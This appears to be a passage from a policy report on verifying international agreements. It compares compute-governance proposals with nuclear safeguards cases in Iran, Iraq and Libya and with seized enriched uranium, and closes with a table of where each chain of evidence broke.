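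No AI agreement between governments appears to have an equivalent process. The incident channel between the United States and China has no published procedure for investigating a report or settling a dispute. Under American export controls, the Commerce Department investigates, decides and imposes penalties itself, as it did when it restricted sales to Megaspeed. This can be quick, but a rival government would have little reason to consider the result neutral.

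The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's process for resolving doubts about compliance, but gives states five days rather than ten to answer a request for clarification because AI develops quickly. An executive council could ask a technical body to collect documents, hold closed meetings of experts and recommend a solution. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring of the state, restrict its AI work or make it give up hardware. Losing the hardware could remove some of the gain from cheating, but the council would still depend on its members' willingness to act and the state's willingness to comply.

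Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly costly responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask for clarification.
2. Carry out a focused investigation.
3. Demand more intrusive checks in a limited area.
4. Demand a temporary pause of a computing cluster.
5. Impose a partial penalty.

A pause could stop a violation before it is complete, but it would be expensive if the alarm were false. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, pausing 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day. The parties could agree in advance who would pay if the host turned out to be honest. For a confirmed serious violation, Baker and colleagues list stronger responses, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and even cyber or military attacks. They hope the threat of these measures would make using them unnecessary.

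Much of the procedure between an alarm and a penalty remains unwritten. Scher and Thiergart leave collective decision-making out of their survey. Cankaya says an investigation should end by attributing the mismatch to either technical error or malice, but doesn't specify what the investigation would involve. Nuclear inspectors cannot always determine the cause of a mismatch, so an AI agreement would also need to specify what happens when the cause remains unknown, including whether the data centre may keep running.

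## Cases in which provenance could not be established

Nuclear inspectors have several times reported that they could not explain a discrepancy, and governments then had to decide what to do. Iran is the largest case still open. The other cases are Iraq's destruction of its own weapons, Libya's purchase of uranium, and several small seizures of highly enriched uranium in Europe.

### Uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad

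Iran says it has declared all its nuclear material and activities to the IAEA. It describes Varamin, a site near Tehran, as a former works for extracting sodium sulphate, and Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a place for warehouses and scrap.

Inspectors swiped surfaces at Turquzabad in February 2019 and at Varamin in August 2020, and found man-made uranium particles at both sites. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025), the IAEA judges that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. Iran milled uranium ore there and converted it into oxide and, on a laboratory scale, into uranium hexafluoride. The particles found at Varamin are consistent with that work.

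The IAEA thinks that containers from the Varamin plant ended up at Turquzabad, but some of the contamination there must have another source. Inspectors found slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. A plant that only converts natural uranium would produce neither.

Inspectors would need the containers to find that source. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises the agency's account, in which Iran sorted the equipment from Varamin by level of contamination and packed it into 13 containers, five of which it considered essential. The agency believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown place. Satellite images show people scraping the ground at Turquzabad from November of that year, three months before inspectors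 took their samples. Iran says that workers dismantled every container at the site. It promised to show where the pieces went but had not done so by February 2025.

Iran's reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), argues that saboteurs probably contaminated both sites. It also objects that the agency relied on forged documents from Israel and on a single poor satellite image to link the two places. Sabotage is possible, since analysing a particle cannot identify who left it. But the saboteurs would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at one site and particles typical of conversion at the other, and the reply offers to supply evidence of sabotage but includes none. The objection to the Israeli documents matters more for the detailed history of the sites than for the presence of uranium, because inspectors collected the samples themselves.

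In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the sites it had investigated in Iran, and possibly others, belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). The agency could not determine whether Iran had used up the material from these sites, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. On 12 June, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons.

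The agency has closed its files on two other sites without accepting Iran's account of either. Iran had cleared and levelled the ground at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, in 2003 and 2004, and the agency closed that file because inspectors saw no prospect of learning more. At Marivan, Iran offered a possible explanation for particles of depleted uranium. The agency still maintains its original assessment of what happened at both sites.

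### Uranium missing from a laboratory

Another discrepancy concerns the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran made uranium metal in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran later declared how much uranium remained in the waste. In 2022, workers at a plant in Isfahan dissolved the waste and some metal items. Together these should have contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but inspectors measured a different amount.

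Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, which balanced the books at Isfahan. But the corrected accounts showed less uranium in the waste than Iran had declared twenty years earlier, so the difference was now unaccounted for at the laboratory. For example, if a laboratory starts with 100 kg of uranium, it might report 60 kg of metal and 40 kg in waste. If the waste holds only 30 kg, changing the receiving plant's books to 30 kg balances them but leaves 10 kg missing at the laboratory.

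The IAEA says measurement error cannot explain the missing uranium. Iran answers that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seals are good evidence that nobody removed uranium after 2003, but they cannot show what happened to it before then.

According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA connects the missing uranium with about 10 kg of undeclared metal, some of which went into devices that produce neutrons to start the chain reaction in a bomb. This is a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes, so the concern is mainly about what Iran learned from using the metal.

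### Centrifuges that nobody counted

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made rotors and bellows, two important centrifuge parts. Inspectors could follow the parts from the workshop to the enrichment plant and check that none went elsewhere.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped carrying out its commitments. In February 2021 Iran ended inspectors' access to the workshops. Crisis Group records that, while Iran was withholding access to the monitoring equipment, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned the board that his confidence in continuity of knowledge was declining. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

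Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at Iran's declared plants, but they did not know how many Iran had made. Before the attacks of June 2025, the plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 groups called cascades, or about 160 in each. If Iran's workshops had made 1 per cent more than the declared plants received, Iran would have had some 200 spare machines, enough for another cascade. Inspectors could not have detected this surplus by later counting the machines at the declared plants.

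The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency will not be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water, or uranium ore concentrate. This loss also makes the search for the enriched uranium harder. If inspectors knew that Iran had no spare centrifuges, a missing cylinder of uranium would be less worrying, because Iran would have fewer ways to enrich it further.

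### The stockpile after June 2025

The agency's last reliable figures for Iran's enriched uranium date from just before the war. Inspectors had checked the stock on 17 May 2025 and visited two of the three working enrichment plants on 10 and 11 June. The agency combined their findings with Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records to estimate the stock of uranium hexafluoride as of 13 June.

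| Enrichment | Uranium | Most uranium-235 it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg |

The uranium enriched up to 60 per cent matters most, because it is the closest to weapon grade. It could contain more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the other 8 kg. The baseline was therefore good, though not perfect, when the bombing began.

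That day, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer of material from a safeguarded site. The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran has not said whether it moved the uranium or where it is.

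The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium once a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb quickly. By the end of July 2025 it was reminding Iran that a check was overdue, according to a report from that September. An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 briefly improved access. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other undamaged sites, according to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet. European governments had meanwhile started the process of restoring UN sanctions, and Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

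Without access, inspectors have relied on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. Satellite images cannot show what a lorry is carrying. 440.9 kg of uranium would take up only about 130 litres as solid uranium hexafluoride, although operators have to divide it among small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran again on 28 February.

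On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA watched. Trump declared it over on 8 July. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, gives this account in a Persian text of the IAEA's November report.

In that report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify or locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The last inspections of the enrichment plants had taken place seventeen months earlier. In March, Grossi had said he suspected that a considerable amount of the highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). This is a reasonable guess, since Iran had stored it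 there, but no inspector has seen it since.

### The plant nobody has inspected

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors arranged to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began, and they have never been inside. The IAEA said in its November report that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

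The agency lacks even a baseline for this plant. At Fordow, an older enrichment plant, it knows which cascades were running on 10 June 2025 and can compare them with whatever remains. For the new plant it has only a name and Iran's statement that the site was attacked. Murphy and Götz write that diplomats suspect the plant is in the same tunnel complex. If the diplomats are right, the uranium and a place to enrich it could be close together, but the plant might also be an empty hall. In February 2026 the agency offered to begin by examining the design documents in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed site, but this offer did not lead to an examination either.

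### Inspection under threat of attack

Iran argues that normal inspections cannot take place while the United States threatens to attack again. In February 2026 it called them "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 3 November it wrote that President Trump's public threats against its nuclear sites had removed the conditions needed for safe inspections. China and Russia supported Iran at the board's November session. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that the three countries asked for credible assurances that neither attacks nor threats would recur. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran.

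Iran also fears that inspections could help an attacker. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear sites. But it insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. That agreement requires Iran to submit a special report on the material and the damaged plants after an event such as an attack. Grossi has offered to adapt inspections to Iran's safety and security concerns, and in October he suggested returning to the Cairo agreement.

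Iran's practical concern is serious. A report stating where it had moved the uranium would help an attacker, and the inspectors' visit to Fordow three days before the war began did not deter the attackers. The concern is weaker for undamaged sites in well-known locations. Iran admitted inspectors to the Tehran Research Reactor in the autumn of 2025 but kept them out in 2026, while continuing to allow inspections at Bushehr. The danger of attack may explain part of the difference, but Iran may also be using access as a bargaining tool.

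A cryptographic commitment could solve a small part of this problem. Iran could commit now to a list of each cylinder's number, contents and location, and reveal the list once the threat had passed. Inspectors would still have to find and measure the cylinders.

### What a failure to verify means

The agency's statement that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" describes a limit on its knowledge and does not prove diversion. The Iranian outlet Tabnak makes this point in introducing the report, and it is correct, though the outlet has an obvious interest in making it. Grossi has likewise said that Iran's stock would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

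The uranium could be intact in the tunnels, buried under rubble, in a safer store that Iran has not declared, or in the process of being diverted to a weapons programme. Satellite images and Iran's silence are compatible with all four possibilities. Moving the uranium to an undeclared store would break Iran's safeguards agreement but would not in itself amount to making a bomb.

Even a full inspection might not establish whether material had been diverted. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains one significant quantity. If inspectors recovered 400 kg of the original 441 kg, the missing 41 kg would be almost enough for a first bomb. It could have been diverted, or the bombing could have burst a few cylinders and scattered their contents. Inspectors would have to look for contamination in the ruins to determine which had happened, and later attacks may have disturbed that evidence.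 Rebuilding the baseline would give them a reliable figure for the material that exists now but would leave a permanent gap in its history.

In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China, which supported Iran's conditions in November, can each veto new sanctions.

### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq declared only some, and that summer it secretly destroyed many of the rest. It admitted part of this in 1992 but concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. From then on, Iraq claimed that the missing weapons no longer existed.

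To reconstruct the destruction, UN inspectors dug up the pits where Iraq said it had buried the remains, compared what they found with Iraqi records, and interviewed people who had taken part. Each kind of evidence could support the others. A witness might say which lorries went to a pit, a transport log might give the date, and the pit might contain the right number of fragments. But witnesses could repeat an official story, and Iraq had already submitted several false declarations.

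The method worked well for missiles. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 of them, so inspectors had a total that did not depend on Iraq's declarations, and metal parts survive explosion and burial. The inspectors eventually accounted for all but two missiles. Anthrax was much harder to verify. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and poured it away. No supplier could confirm how much Iraq had made, and inspectors could not determine from contaminated soil how much Iraq had poured there or whether it had kept some.

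Inspectors therefore estimated that Iraq could have made up to about 25,000 litres of anthrax with its equipment and the nutrients it had bought for growing bacteria. This was an upper limit on production rather than a measurement of what existed, like an estimate of the most computation a group of chips could have performed.

Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had provided "no convincing evidence" that it had destroyed its anthrax. In February he discussed a document suggesting that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed, but said he could not exclude it. Inspectors should reach this kind of finding when the evidence is inconclusive.

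The American and British governments read the gap as evidence of hidden weapons. In his State of the Union address that January, President George W. Bush cited the figure of 25,000 litres and said Saddam Hussein had given no evidence that he had destroyed the material. Iraq's record of lying made suspicion reasonable. But if Iraq had poured the anthrax into the ground twelve years earlier, it could no longer produce it, and proving that it had been destroyed was almost impossible. New excavations were under way when the invasion began in March.

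The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological agent soon after the war, but it lacked evidence that all of the agent had been destroyed. One reason was that Iraqi scientists, by their own account, had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too afraid of him to tell anyone where. Inspectors could have recorded the destruction if they had watched it, but thirteen years later the survey group could not fully reconstruct it, even with access to the whole country.

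### Libya's uranium hexafluoride

After giving up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, Libya told inspectors that it had bought uranium hexafluoride through A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, including a large cylinder that arrived in 2001 containing more than 1.5 tonnes. Libya knew who the middlemen were but apparently not where the uranium came from. The main candidates were Pakistan, where Khan worked, and North Korea.

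In 2005 American officials told reporters that government scientists were about 90 per cent certain that the uranium came from North Korea. The scientists had no North Korean sample to compare it with, so they relied largely on elimination, having found that it did not match the samples they had from elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than a match, because the true source might have been missing from their collection. Press reports also mentioned traces of North Korean plutonium on the outside of a container. These would suggest where the container had been, but somebody could have filled it in another country.

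The IAEA later also leaned towards North Korea, but had no reference sample to confirm this. The answer also depends on what "origin" means. North Korea may have produced the uranium and Pakistani members of the network may have sold it on, in which case its history would include both countries.

In 2005, American officials used the finding about where the uranium was made to press China, Japan and South Korea for a harder line on North Korea. According to later press reports, they did not mention Pakistan's part in the sale. Even if the finding was correct, this omission could have given the three governments a false idea of who had supplied Libya.

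### Seized uranium without a confirmed source

In May 1999 Bulgarian customs officers searched a car at Ruse, on the border with Romania, and found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a glass ampoule inside a small lead container lined with yellow wax. In 2001 French police seized a smaller amount in very similar packaging in Paris, and in 2011 Moldovan police seized another few grams in Chisinau. Sellers in such cases usually claim they can obtain much more.

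Laboratories found that the uranium in all three seizures was enriched to a little over 70 per cent. The Bulgarian sample also contained a high share of uranium-236, which showed that the uranium had been recovered from used fuel. Few plants have processed such fuel. These findings and the packaging make it likely that the three samples came from one stock, and many analysts suspect a plant in the former Soviet Union.

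No government has publicly confirmed that the uranium was its own. To establish its provenance, investigators would need a reference sample or production records from the suspected plant. They would also need to know when the uranium left and who took it, which a match with the plant's product would not show.

The material balance is unlikely to help. In a plant that processes a tonne of uranium a year, ten grams is 0.001 per cent of throughput, far below any realistic measurement error, so the plant's managers may never have known that anything was missing.

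The uranium from the three seizures totals less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but the concern is that more may remain outside official control. The first and third seizures were twelve years apart, so someone may have held a larger quantity throughout that time, or several people may have taken a few grams each. The seizures alone are not enough to determine which happened.

### Where each chain broke

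These gaps differ in how easily inspectors could close them. Lost access is the most reversible, because Iran could admit inspectors at any time, but the longer they are kept out, the more history they will have to reconstruct. Supplying a missing reference sample is technically simple, but states withhold it for political reasons. Inspectors can sometimes correct a false baseline if the host opens its records, as South Africa did. An unwitnessed event is usually the hardest gap to close, because the evidence may have disappeared with the material.

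The table also includes North Korea's first declaration, the Mayak store and smuggled AI chips, where the same breaks occurred.

| Case | Where the chain broke | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin and Turquzabad | False or incomplete baseline | What was in the containers and where they went |
| Uranium metal from the Tehran laboratory | False or incomplete baseline | Whether Iran used the missing uranium, mixed it with other stock or still has it |
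| Iran's centrifuge parts since 2021 | Lost access | How many centrifuges Iran made |
| Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025 | Lost access | Where it is and how much survives |
| The new plant at Isfahan | Lost access, before inspectors had a baseline | Its exact location and whether it holds nuclear material |
| Iraq's weapons in 1991 | Unwitnessed event, after a false baseline | How much anthrax Iraq made and poured away |
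| Libya's uranium hexafluoride | Missing reference sample | Who produced it, beyond a likely answer |
| Bulgarian, French and Moldovan seizures | Missing reference sample | Which plant lost the uranium and how much more is missing |
| North Korea's plutonium in 1992 | False or incomplete baseline, then lost access | How much North Korea had separated |
| Plutonium planned for Mayak | Unwitnessed event | Whether it came from warheads |
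| AI chips resold through shell companies | Unwitnessed event | Who has the chips now |
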